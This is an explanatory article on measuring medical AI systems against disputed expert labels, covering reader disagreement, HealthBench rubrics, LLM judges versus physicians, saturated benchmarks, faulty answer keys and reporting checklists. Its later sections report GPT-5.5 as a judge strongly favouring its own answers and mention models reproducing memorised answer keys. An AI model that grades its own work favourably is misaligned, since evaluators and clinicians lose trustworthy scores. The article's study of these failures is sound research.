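One reader per case is the cheapest way to tell which system is better when the cases are free, for instance because a hospital already has thousands of stored X-rays, but it is the most expensive once each case costs as much as five readings. Calling a third reader only to break ties gives the same majority labels as having three readers label every case, with a quarter fewer readings.

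The cheapest design for ranking systems may be a poor one for other purposes. With one reader per case, the better system would score only about 79%, and the evaluator would have no second readings to estimate the ceiling from. A reasonable compromise is to have one reader label most cases and several readers label a random subset.

For graded scores, adding readers per case can be more useful than adding cases. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated a near-perfect model and a slightly worse one, using patterns from real ratings of how toxic or offensive online posts were. When they scored the models by average distance from the mean human rating, a fixed total number of ratings was better at separating the two if it was spread over fewer items with more ratings each, in some cases as many as 100. Even with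 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference reliably.

When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. Extra ratings make each average more precise, which directly stabilizes a distance-based score, but they seldom change which model is closer. Their simulated models also gave as many answers per item as there were human ratings, so some of the benefit of extra ratings may have come from the extra model answers. An evaluator who measures how closely a system matches dermatologists' severity scores should therefore expect to need more readers per case than one who tests whether a system detects fractures.

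All of these calculations assume that readers make independent mistakes. To check for shared mistakes, the evaluator should spend part of the budget on outside evidence, such as CT scans, for a random sample of patients. If scans for 150 of the 761 cases show that 15 of the panel's labels are wrong, the panel's error rate is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 16%. The 94% ceiling in the table would then be too high, and about 90% would be a better estimate.

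## Language-model benchmarks scored by physicians

When a chatbot answers a medical question in its own words, there is no single correct text to compare the answer with. Most recent benchmarks therefore use a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or shouldn't do. Physicians write the rubric, and an automatic grader, usually another language model, decides which items the answer meets. Physicians may disagree about which items belong on the list, whether an answer meets an item, and whether the automatic grader got it right.

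### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 does the grading. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists accuracy, safety, communication and appropriate escalation among the qualities that the rubrics assess.

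Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *MDIA* (2026) reports that a newer version, HealthBench Professional, divides the points an answer earns by the positive points available and averages the result over all conversations.

Suppose a patient describes chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began, and subtracts 8 for suggesting an unsafe drug dose. An answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, doesn't ask when the pain began, and suggests a dose that some physicians would call unsafe. If the grader thinks the dose is unsafe, the answer scores (10 − 8) / 15, or 13%. Otherwise it scores 10 / 15, or 67%.

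Random grading mistakes mostly average out over thousands of criteria, but consistent ones don't. For example, HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for answer length because length can bias automatic graders.

### Two clinicians, two rubrics

A rubric is an expert opinion, and another expert might have written a different one. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for software that turns recordings of medical visits into chart notes. Two clinicians independently wrote a rubric for each of 823 cases, and an AI scoring agent applied both rubrics to the same ten notes.

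If the two clinicians valued the same things, their rubrics would rank the notes in the same order. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The median tau was between 0.47 and 0.57 for the first four versions of the software. A tau of 0.5 means that the rubrics put about three-quarters of all pairs of notes in the same order, ignoring ties. The scoring agent gave almost the same scores when it repeated the scoring, so most of the disagreement must have come from the clinicians' rubrics.

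A benchmark with one rubric per case hides this disagreement, because every system faces the same list. It could still affect which system wins.

### What 60,896 judgements show

HealthBench has data on whether physicians agree about an answer once the criteria are fixed. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In each judgement, a physician decided whether an answer met one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of answer and criterion (called "cases" below). Of all the judgements, 77% were "met".

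Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variance in these judgements, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4%, so few physicians were much stricter than their colleagues. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 points. The remaining 81.8% of the variance came from differences between individual cases.

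That 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers, which physicians may agree about, because the statistical model had no separate term for the case. The variance between physicians judging the same case is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for roughly 60 of the 81.8 points, and differences between answers for the other 22.

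Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases would split the physicians, but answer length, criterion wording, topic and medical specialty explained almost none of the disagreement. Physicians agreed no more often on cases within their apparent specialty, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

Missing information had the clearest effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some conversations as missing context or ambiguously worded, and others as involving real medical uncertainty.

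| Type of conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Real medical uncertainty made no difference, probably because physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when they don't know the right treatment.

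If physicians had disagreed about conversations with missing context only as often as they did about clear ones, the overall disagreement rate in these cases would have fallen from about 19% to 13%. Adding the missing details might reduce disagreement by less, because the comparison doesn't show that their absence causes it. Conversations with gaps often test whether a chatbot asks for more information, and criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate (30%) of HealthBench's seven groups. Benchmark designers can test the effect by adding the missing details and asking physicians to grade again.

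The data are also seriously limited because 94.1% of the cases have exactly two graders. When two physicians disagree, there is no majority, and nobody can tell whether one of them made a mistake or physicians in general disagree about the case. Agreement between two graders is also weak evidence of consensus. If physicians were unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly split on the other 45%, two graders would disagree at the observed rate, and 29% of their agreements would be due to chance.

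### Does disagreement cap the automatic grader?

GPT-4.1's grades match the physicians' with a macro F1 of 0.709, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met" judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the 22.5% split rate, rather than a fault in GPT-4.1, mechanically caps this figure. The calculation below supports the idea of a cap, but puts it well above 0.709.

Take 2,000 cases and two physicians who each say "met" 77% of the time and disagree on 22.5%.

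| | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: met | 1,315 | 225 | 1,540 |
| First physician: not met | 225 | 235 | 460 |
| Total | 1,540 | 460 | 2,000 |

The F1 for "met" is 1,315/1,540, or 0.85, and the F1 for "not met" is 235/460, or 0.51. The expected expert score is their average, 0.68. This calculation assumes that both physicians pass the same share of answers, but it requires no assumption about who is right.

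Estimating the ceiling requires assuming that each criterion is either truly met or not, and that physicians make independent mistakes at the same rate whether or not it is met. A disagreement rate of 22.5% then means that each physician is wrong on 12.9% of cases, and that the criterion is truly met in 1,728 of the 2,000. A physician would mark 1,505 of these as met, along with 35 of the other 272. A perfect grader's F1 against that physician would be 0.92 for "met" and 0.65 for "not met", which gives a macro F1 of 0.78.

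Other assumptions can fit the same pass rate and disagreement rate but give a different ceiling.

| Assumption about physicians | Highest macro F1 a grader can expect |
|---|---|
| Equal error rates on met and unmet criteria | 0.78 |
| They pass 91% of answers that meet a criterion and 30% of those that don't | 0.80 |
| They never pass an answer that fails a criterion, but reject 15% of those that meet it | 0.76 |
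| Opinion varies smoothly between cases (the beta-binomial model) | 0.76 |
| Unanimous on 55% of cases, evenly split on 45% | 0.75 |

In the last row, the grader reaches a macro F1 of 0.75 only by marking every evenly split case "not met". Marking them all "met" would give the same accuracy but a macro F1 of about 0.46, because macro F1 weights the rarer answer as heavily as the common one.

When two raters pass the same share of answers, macro F1 equals (1 + κ) / 2. The physicians' kappa is about 0.36, so a grader's expected correlation with a single physician is at most the square root of that, about 0.60. The ceiling is therefore at most (1 + 0.60) / 2, or 0.80, which is the top of the range.

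GPT-4.1 is a slightly better grader than one physician, with room for improvement. Its score of 0.709 is a little above the 0.68 expected of another physician and 0.04 to 0.09 below the ceiling. If it passes about as many answers as the physicians do, its correlation with their consensus is about 0.69, compared with 0.60 for a typical physician.

If all physicians make the same mistake on 5% of cases, a perfect grader's macro F1 falls from 0.78 to about 0.74. The ceiling also depends on how the cases are pooled, because part of the physicians' agreement arises from some criteria almost always being met while others often aren't. If macro F1 were calculated separately for each criterion and then averaged, two physicians would score only about 0.62 against each other, and the ceiling would be about 0.75 at most. Physicians' macro F1 against one another also ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's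 themes, so anyone who compares a grader with the physicians should pool the cases in the same way for both.

### Model judges compared with physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas also cite MedHELM, a broad collection of medical tests that Bedi and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, was 0.47 between a language-model jury and clinicians, and 0.43 among clinicians themselves.

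The jury did slightly better than another clinician would, but the ceiling is about 0.66, not 0.43. By the square-root rule for graded scores, 0.66 is roughly how well a judge that reproduced the clinicians' consensus would correlate with one clinician. Borgohain and Mariathas think the jury probably did better because it is more consistent, not because it has better judgement. This fits the earlier finding that consistent systems can beat the agreement rate.

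The paper contrasts MedHELM's 0.43 with its own figure of 2.4% for physicians, but the two aren't comparable. The 2.4% is the share of variance that comes from some physicians being stricter than others, so a low value is good. The HealthBench figure most comparable to the 0.43 is the kappa of about 0.36.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison. Its GRAND-ROUNDS collection contains 9,217 scores from seven published studies in which 11 physicians graded answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Eight language models scored the same answers using the original rubrics. The table shows the best result on each task among the three proprietary models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.

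| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best model's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| *NEJM* Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Real emergency patients at a Boston hospital | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark Diagnostic Cases, scored out of 19 | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Grey Matters cases on managing patients | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

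The best model matched the physicians on three of the five tasks, but an evaluator couldn't have known in advance which model to pick. On the Landmark cases, where Gemini did well, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with the physicians on only 28% to 30% of answers.

The models also differed in how harshly they graded, and their order changed with the material. Claude was the harshest of the three on the diagnostic puzzles, giving an average of 71% where the physicians gave 88%, but the most lenient on the emergency patients. Harshness that varies with the material may change the ranking of systems, whereas always scoring ten points too low would not.

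Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller open model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. On the Landmark cases, its agreement with physicians rose from 46% to 61% after training on 93 scored answers to two cases. On three of the five tasks, the model agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another. It also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies.

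A judge trained on a panel's scores learns that panel's preferences, including its mistakes. If a judge trained on a study's graders reproduces the study's findings, it is useful for testing new systems on the same terms, but this doesn't confirm that the graders were right. Buckley and colleagues suggest training judges on different panels, such as specialists instead of generalists, to see whether a study's conclusions change.

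A panel's rubric can also be too generous. Given only the first 50 tokens of a diagnostic puzzle (about 40 words), GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in its list of ten possibilities in 42% of cases, but ranked it first in only 12%. A rubric that gives credit for a long list therefore rewards good guesses made from very little information.

Evidence from other studies is similarly mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several, including one in which the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria and a jury of models did little better. It recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. High overall agreement can hide poor agreement on a single criterion.

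*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) is a good example of checking an automatic judge against physicians. Three physicians graded answers without knowing which model had written them or what the automatic judges had decided. The study compared the judge with the physicians' majority, used a second judge from a different company, and included extra positive cases to measure how many the judge missed. As the title indicates, the apparent gain in safety depended on which judge scored the answers.

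### Why agreement falls as answers improve

Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of their note-writing software. The median score rose from 84% in the first four versions to about 95% in the last three, mainly because the underlying AI models improved.

| | Versions 1–4 | Versions 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 83–84% | 94–95% |
| Agreement between two clinicians' rubrics (tau) | 0.47–0.57 | 0.38–0.43 |
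| Agreement between clinicians' and AI-written rubrics (tau) | 0.34–0.44 | 0.42–0.46 |

The clinicians' rubrics stayed the same and only the notes changed, so the clinicians had not become less consistent. When most notes are good, small differences in what each clinician values decide the ranking.

The reliability calculation for graded scores shows the size of this effect. If real differences in quality account for 60% of the variation in a rubric's scores and each clinician's personal emphasis accounts for the other 40%, two clinicians' scores correlate at 0.60. If the variance in real quality halves and the variance from personal emphasis stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.43 (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4)).

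In HealthBench, physicians rarely disagree about answers that nearly all of them pass, so raw agreement on whether a criterion is met will rise as answers improve. Agreement about which of two good answers is better will fall.

In the last three versions, the AI-written rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rubrics as well as the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other, but mainly because agreement among the clinicians' rubrics had fallen. Shah and colleagues also credit improvement in the AI-written rubrics, but they appear to have used the same 823 AI-written rubrics for all seven versions. The rise in agreement between the AI-written and clinicians' rubrics more likely comes from changes in the notes or from the growing number of tied scores.

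An AI rubric costs about 2 cents and a clinician's about $29.50, so there is a strong commercial reason to accept evidence that AI can replace clinicians. Canvas Medical, which makes the software, funded the study. A stronger test of whether an AI judge can replace clinicians would use answers of widely varying quality, on which clinicians agree well enough for a poor judge to stand out.

### How the newest models score

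HealthBench no longer separates current models well. In autumn 2026, *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that audits medical benchmarks, tested eight models on it, from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 down to much smaller ones. The standard deviation of their scores was 4 points or less, so the project left HealthBench out of its index.

Physician disagreement probably isn't the main cause of the narrow spread between models, although a low ceiling would also produce one. If the automatic grader made random mistakes as often as the physicians in the symmetric example, 12.9% of the time, the gaps between models would shrink by about a quarter. A 4-point spread would then have been about 5.4 points with a perfect grader, which is still narrow.

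Older results show a tradeoff between agreement and difficulty. In an OpenAI chart of GPT-5-generation models, scores on the full benchmark ranged from 32.0 for GPT-4o to 67.2 for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The same two models scored 88.7 and 95.7 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated. The agreed criteria were sound, but nearly every model met them, so that part of the benchmark was close to saturated.

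HealthBench Professional is harder. Its builders narrowed 15,079 conversations between clinicians and chatbots to 525. *MDIA* reports a score of 43.7 for physician-written answers. *InclusionMed* reports the following scores for some of the newest models in the three largest categories of work.

| Model | Treatment planning | Research and teaching | Assessment and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.3 | 61.4 | 67.7 |
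| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.1 | 62.4 | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.4 | 60.0 | 62.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.5 | 57.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.8 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 34.3 | 38.8 | 47.9 |

The leading models score well above the physicians' 43.7, which again shows that an expert's score isn't a ceiling. The remaining 35 points or so could be room for improvement, or some could depend on criteria that other physicians would reject. Having a second group of physicians write rubrics for some of the cases would help separate the two.

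*InclusionMed* ran each case eight times per model, which reduces chance variation in the models' answers but not any error in the rubrics. Some of its finer comparisons also use few cases. For example, the ten leading models scored highest on patient communication, with a median of 69.1, but that category has at most 32 cases.

### Wrong answer keys in exam questions

Multiple-choice tests such as MedQA, whose questions resemble those of the US medical licensing exam, have one answer in the key for each question, so no grader needs to interpret anything. But the key may be wrong, or outdated because medical guidelines have changed. Physicians can correct such errors once they find them, whereas more careful checking won't remove a real split of opinion.

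A few wrong answer keys hardly affect the gap between systems. By the earlier formula for five-option questions, a 3% error rate shrinks the gap by less than 4%. The same error rate matters much more when scores are near the top, because it would lower the ceiling to 97%, and several systems already score close to that.

*OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, September 2026) reported that a model from OpenEvidence, whose AI tool answers physicians' clinical questions, had scored 100% on MedQA. A perfect score means either that the answer key has no errors or that the model gave the same wrong answers as the key. A model can do this if it saw the questions and answers in training, so a perfect score is a reason to audit the key.

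To save time when auditing an answer key, physicians can first recheck the questions on which several strong models give the same answer and the key gives a different one. They should also check a random sample of the remaining questions, because models that have memorised the key will repeat its mistakes. *InclusionMed*'s audit of benchmarks included checks for wrong reference answers, outdated guidelines and leaked test material. *InclusionMed* then excluded three medical knowledge tests because at least three models scored 85 or more on each, and further corrections to their keys wouldn't make them much better at distinguishing the strongest models.

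### General models against specialised clinical tools

In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared three general models with two specialised tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, in *Nature Medicine*. They used 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench items scored by a panel of three AI models, and 100 questions based on real queries from physicians (Spichak 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Three physicians from a group of twelve rated each answer to the last set without knowing which system had written it. heise online's *Medicine* gives the scores for the first two sets.

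| System | MedQA | HealthBench items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

The general models also came out ahead on the real questions, as TechTarget reported.

On MedQA, Gemini answered 39 more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, far more than chance would explain. Claude's lead over OpenEvidence was only three questions out of 500, and a few errors in the answer key could reverse it. Peer reviewers pointed out that general models may have seen the answers in training, which would raise their scores even on questions where the key is wrong.

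A consistent bias in the AI panel could explain the gap of 14 points or more on the HealthBench items, but random grading mistakes can't, because they tend to make systems look more alike. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic tendency for models to favour their own answers on the four tasks where they tested this, but a later study found a strong tendency in GPT-5.5.

Random disagreement among physicians also matters less for the real questions than it seems. Suppose their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, had a standard deviation of 0.7, and disagreement accounted for 70% of the variance. With 300 ratings per system, disagreement would add only about 0.1 points of uncertainty to the difference between two systems. The bigger risk is that the twelve physicians shared a preference. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told Spichak that general models write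 more fluently and would benefit from this kind of rating.

The later study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite result. In it, 149 physicians, each working within their own specialty, compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. The general models were Gemini 3.1 Pro again and newer versions of GPT and Claude. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer more often than the other system's, by 24.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8). OpenEvidence also led on the other four qualities they rated.

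Physicians who compared the same two answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time. Their weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the qualities and only 0.09 on how easily a reader could verify the answer. With agreement that low, the study can't show whether Claude or Gemini is more accurate, since their accuracy margins were −1.5 and −2.1 points. OpenEvidence's lead is too large to come from random disagreement.

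Random disagreement also can't explain why the two studies reached opposite conclusions. The studies differ in several other ways:

- **Questions.** Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence's own users. They also tried questions from HealthBench, where OpenEvidence still led on accuracy but by 14.1 points.
- **Raters.** OpenEvidence helped to collect the data and paid the physicians, about half of whom had accounts with it. Its lead was smaller among those without accounts, but did not disappear.
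- **Length.** GPT-5.5 came last, and its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. Every system had a positive margin on accuracy when its answer was the longer one.
- **Versions.** The second study used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in place of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both.

OpenEvidence also accuses the NYU team of a conflict of interest, saying the researchers had wanted access to its software for a competing product. Oermann says the team disclosed its relevant interests.

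Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best but ordered the other systems differently. The average rank correlation with the physicians was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. A panel of all three did no better than chance, at −0.07. These correlations are imprecise because there were only four systems to rank, but they give little reason to trust an AI panel to settle the dispute.

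Having a second panel of physicians rate the same answers could show how much each ranking depends on the raters. Feng and colleagues released their questions, answers and ratings, so other researchers can do this with their study. The NYU team published its scoring guide and some sample questions, but not the full set.

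## Reporting a ceiling in a study

A score of 75% may come from a poor system or from one that has almost reached the benchmark's ceiling. Readers can tell the difference only if the researchers report how they made the reference labels, how often the labellers disagreed and what another expert would score. Researchers who collected several readings per case already have most of this information, which fits into a paragraph, a small table and a data file.

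### What to include

| Where | What to report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Who labelled the cases, their experience and instructions, and whether they saw the patient's record or the AI's answers | Judge whether another panel would have given similar labels |
| Methods | The number of independent readings per case, and whether the same people read every case | Check that there are enough readings to estimate error rates |
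| Methods | How conflicting readings became one label: a vote, a discussion or a senior reader's decision | Work out which ceiling applies |
| Methods | How the researchers estimated the ceiling, what they assumed, and whether they chose the method before testing the system | Rule out a method chosen to suit the score |
| Results | Raw agreement, chance-corrected agreement and the share of positive labels | Calculate a range for the ceiling |
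| Results | The number of cases with each split of votes | Test the assumptions behind the ceiling |
| Results | The estimated ceiling, with its interval | See how much room for improvement is left |
| Results | The expected expert score, preferably from experts who did not label the cases | Compare the system with a doctor |
| Results | Scores at each level of expert agreement, with the number of positive and negative cases | See whether the system fails on clear cases |
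| Abstract | The source of the labels, the system's score, the expected expert score and the ceiling | Avoid misreading the headline score |
| Data file | Each reader's answer on each case, under a code instead of a name | Recalculate everything |

Kappa is not enough to estimate a ceiling without the share of positive labels. Suppose two readers have a kappa of 0.25. If half of their labels are positive, they agree on 62.5% of cases, and the accuracy ceiling for a model scored against one reader is between 62.5% and 75%. If only 5% are positive, they agree on 93% of cases, and the ceiling is between 93% and 96%.

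Hospitals that can't release data on individual patients can instead publish the number of cases that received each pattern of votes. Five readers answering yes or no can produce only 32 patterns, so a 32-row table shows how each reader voted without describing any single patient. For the cardiomegaly X-rays, the six published vote totals suggest that one strict radiologist caused much of the disagreement, but confirming this would require the 32 counts.

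### A worked example

The paragraph below reports the cardiomegaly results, including a ceiling estimate that failed its check. The AI system is Gemini 3, and the figures come from Elangovan and colleagues or from calculations on their data.

> Five radiologists independently judged whether the heart was enlarged on each of 500 chest X-rays, and the majority's answer is the reference label. They were unanimous on 162 X-rays, split four to one on 196 and three to two on 142. Pairs of them agreed on 67% of X-rays on average (95% confidence interval 65% to 69%; Fleiss's kappa 0.25). Three other radiologists matched the reference label on 81% of X-rays on average (roughly 74% to 88%, wide because there were only three). The ceiling is therefore probably at least 81%. The estimate from a beta-binomial model was 84%, but the model assumes exchangeable readers and did not fit the votes, so the upper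 limit is unknown. The AI system matched the reference label on 75% of X-rays.

A full paper would also describe the radiologists' experience and instructions, and give a confidence interval for the six-point gap between the system and the three radiologists. Calculating that interval requires the system's and each radiologist's answer on every X-ray.

The table that goes with the paragraph separates the X-rays that the panel labelled enlarged from those it labelled normal.

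| Panel's vote | Labelled enlarged: system agreed | Labelled enlarged: radiologists agreed | Labelled normal: system agreed | Labelled normal: radiologists agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three to two | 54 of 72 (75%) | 62% | 35 of 70 (50%) | 70% |
| Four to one | 60 of 73 (82%) | 72% | 81 of 123 (66%) | 83% |
| Unanimous | 4 of 6 (67%) | 78% | 143 of 156 (92%) | 99% |
| All | 118 of 151 (78%) | 68% | 259 of 349 (74%) | 87% |

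The system agreed with the panel more often than the radiologists did when the label was "enlarged", and less often when it was "normal". It reported an enlarged heart on 208 X-rays, while each of the three radiologists reported one on about 150. The overall F1 scores of 0.66 and 0.68 do not show this difference.

One sentence in the abstract is enough to report the ceiling: "The system agreed with the majority of five radiologists on 75% of X-rays, compared with 81% for three other radiologists, and the highest attainable agreement is probably at least 81%." An abstract that gave only the two F1 scores would also be accurate, but most readers would conclude that the system was about as good as a radiologist.

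### Agreement or accuracy

The model paragraph uses "matched" and "agreed" because the labels are opinions. This follows 2021 advice from Mermel, Po-Hsuan Cameron Chen and Yun Liu at Google Health, who say researchers can claim accuracy only with a true reference standard. In their view, researchers can't declare for themselves that they have one, because that depends on accepted opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators.

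The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the same distinction in its 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, which replaces "sensitivity" with "positive percent agreement" and "specificity" with "negative percent agreement". Authors should say whose positives they are counting, because the percentage can depend on it. The system agreed with the panel on 78% of the X-rays the panel called enlarged, but the panel agreed with the system on only 57% of those the system called enlarged.

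A simple calculation shows why the wording matters. Suppose a system agrees with a panel on 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a second, equally qualified panel also agrees with the first on 70. The system's agreement with the second panel could be anywhere from 40% to 100%:

- If the system and the second panel depart from the first panel on the same 30 cases, they give the same answer on all 100.
- If they depart from it on different cases, they disagree with each other on 60 and agree on 40.
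- If their departures are unrelated, they agree on about 58.

The system's 70% is its agreement with one particular panel. Measured against another panel, it could look perfect or worse than guessing. If the second panel reproduced 95% of the first panel's labels, the system's score could range only from 65% to 75%. When a study reports how reproducible its labels are, readers can judge how far its score might move.

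Reporting "agreement" instead of "accuracy" doesn't improve the labels, and many readers will take "78% agreement" to mean the same as "78% sensitivity". The distinction is most useful when researchers have biopsy results for some patients and a panel's opinion for the rest, because they can then report accuracy for the first group and agreement for the others.

### What reporting guidelines cover

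Many journals ask authors to complete a checklist of what their paper reports. Four recent checklists for medical AI all cover the labels, but none includes the ceiling.

STARD-AI applies to studies of diagnostic accuracy, and more than 240 people helped to develop it (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). Under *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors state who labelled the data, describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, and report whether the labellers knew the AI's results. No item mentions the number of readings per case or the agreement between readers, although a strict editor could insist on the number of readings as part of a repeatable description.

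The 2024 update of the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) replaces "ground truth" with "reference standard" because a label may be uncertain. Authors following it report the number of annotators, their qualifications and the likely errors in the reference standard. One item covers disagreement, but it joins measuring, reducing and resolving it with "and/or", so authors can comply by explaining how they broke ties, without giving an agreement figure.

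*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to covering the information needed to estimate a ceiling. Under this guideline, researchers who had people label their data report the number of annotators, the share of the data that more than one person labelled, and the agreement between them. If they give raw agreement on yes-or-no labels, readers can calculate a range for the ceiling.

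*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) is a 44-item checklist for studies of foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models. The checklist items include the number of annotators and how they settled disagreements. Agreement statistics are required only for the people who grade the model's answers, not for those who made the reference labels.

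| | STARD-AI | CLAIM | TRIPOD-LLM | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers' background | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of labellers | Not explicitly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How conflicts became one label | Not explicitly | Yes | Not explicitly | Yes |
| Agreement between labellers | No | Optional | Yes | Only for graders of the model's answers |
| Comparison with human experts | No | No | Yes | Yes |
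| Scores by level of expert agreement | No | No | No | No |
| Ceiling | No | No | No | No |

Older guidance fills some of the gaps. GRRAS, a 2011 guideline for studies of agreement, covers the number of raters, whether they worked independently, and agreement estimates with their uncertainty. Authors can use it for the labelling part of an AI study, but it doesn't cover how agreement limits a system's score. *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations* (2024) provides a quality checklist for labelling any medical images that people interpret.

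In *AAPM Task Group Report 273*, written on behalf of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, Hadjiiski, Cha and colleagues (2022) note that a system's measured performance can vary substantially with the radiologists who supply the labels. They recommend using more than two experts so that researchers can spot an outlier, but say it is hard to estimate how many a task needs. They advise against using routine radiology reports as the reference standard, because radiologists write them to guide patient care and often word their conclusions in nuanced ways.

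### What researchers report now

Researchers often omit the information readers need to estimate a ceiling. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers approved AI products for eye images, the number of graders is missing for about a third of the datasets, so the share with the three readings per case needed to estimate graders' error rates could be anywhere from 25% to 57%.

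The researchers described the graders of 141 datasets, but mostly by profession or with phrases such as "experienced graders". In 29 of the 131 studies, they compared the product with human graders without a separate reference standard. By Mermel's rule, such a comparison supports only a claim about how well the product agrees with the graders.

Other fields look somewhat better on the number of labellers. According to *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, 33 of 40 studies scored models against human labels, and 26 of those had more than one annotator. But in 10 of the 33, the annotators were trained non-experts, such as medical students, and agreement between such annotators doesn't show what a paediatrician would score.

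Few researchers measure an expert score. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies and found that 47 compared the model with human readers. The share was 15% before the TRIPOD-LLM guideline appeared in July 2024 and 24% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The review ends in December 2024, and many of the later studies were probably complete before the guideline was published, so the review provides little evidence about the guideline's lasting effect.

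A claim to have followed a checklist is weak evidence. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review of 118 papers that used CLAIM. Only 12 included a completed checklist, and 70 mentioned following it without proof. On average, 81% of the claims were valid when checked item by item. Journal reviewers should therefore check that a paper reports the agreement figures.

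### Common mistakes and how to spot them

A paper may mistakenly present the agreement between two experts as the highest possible score. Reviewers can check whether a figure labelled "upper bound" or "human ceiling" is raw agreement or kappa. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, which examines how well models judge whether reports of clinical trials are complete, more carefully treats agreement between trained human assessors as the standard for models to approach. On two items that require judgement, an earlier study found a kappa of 0.53 or 0.54 between two reviewers. That is a sensible minimum target, but by the square-root rule, a model that reproduced the reviewers' consensus could reach a correlation of about 0.73 with one reviewer.

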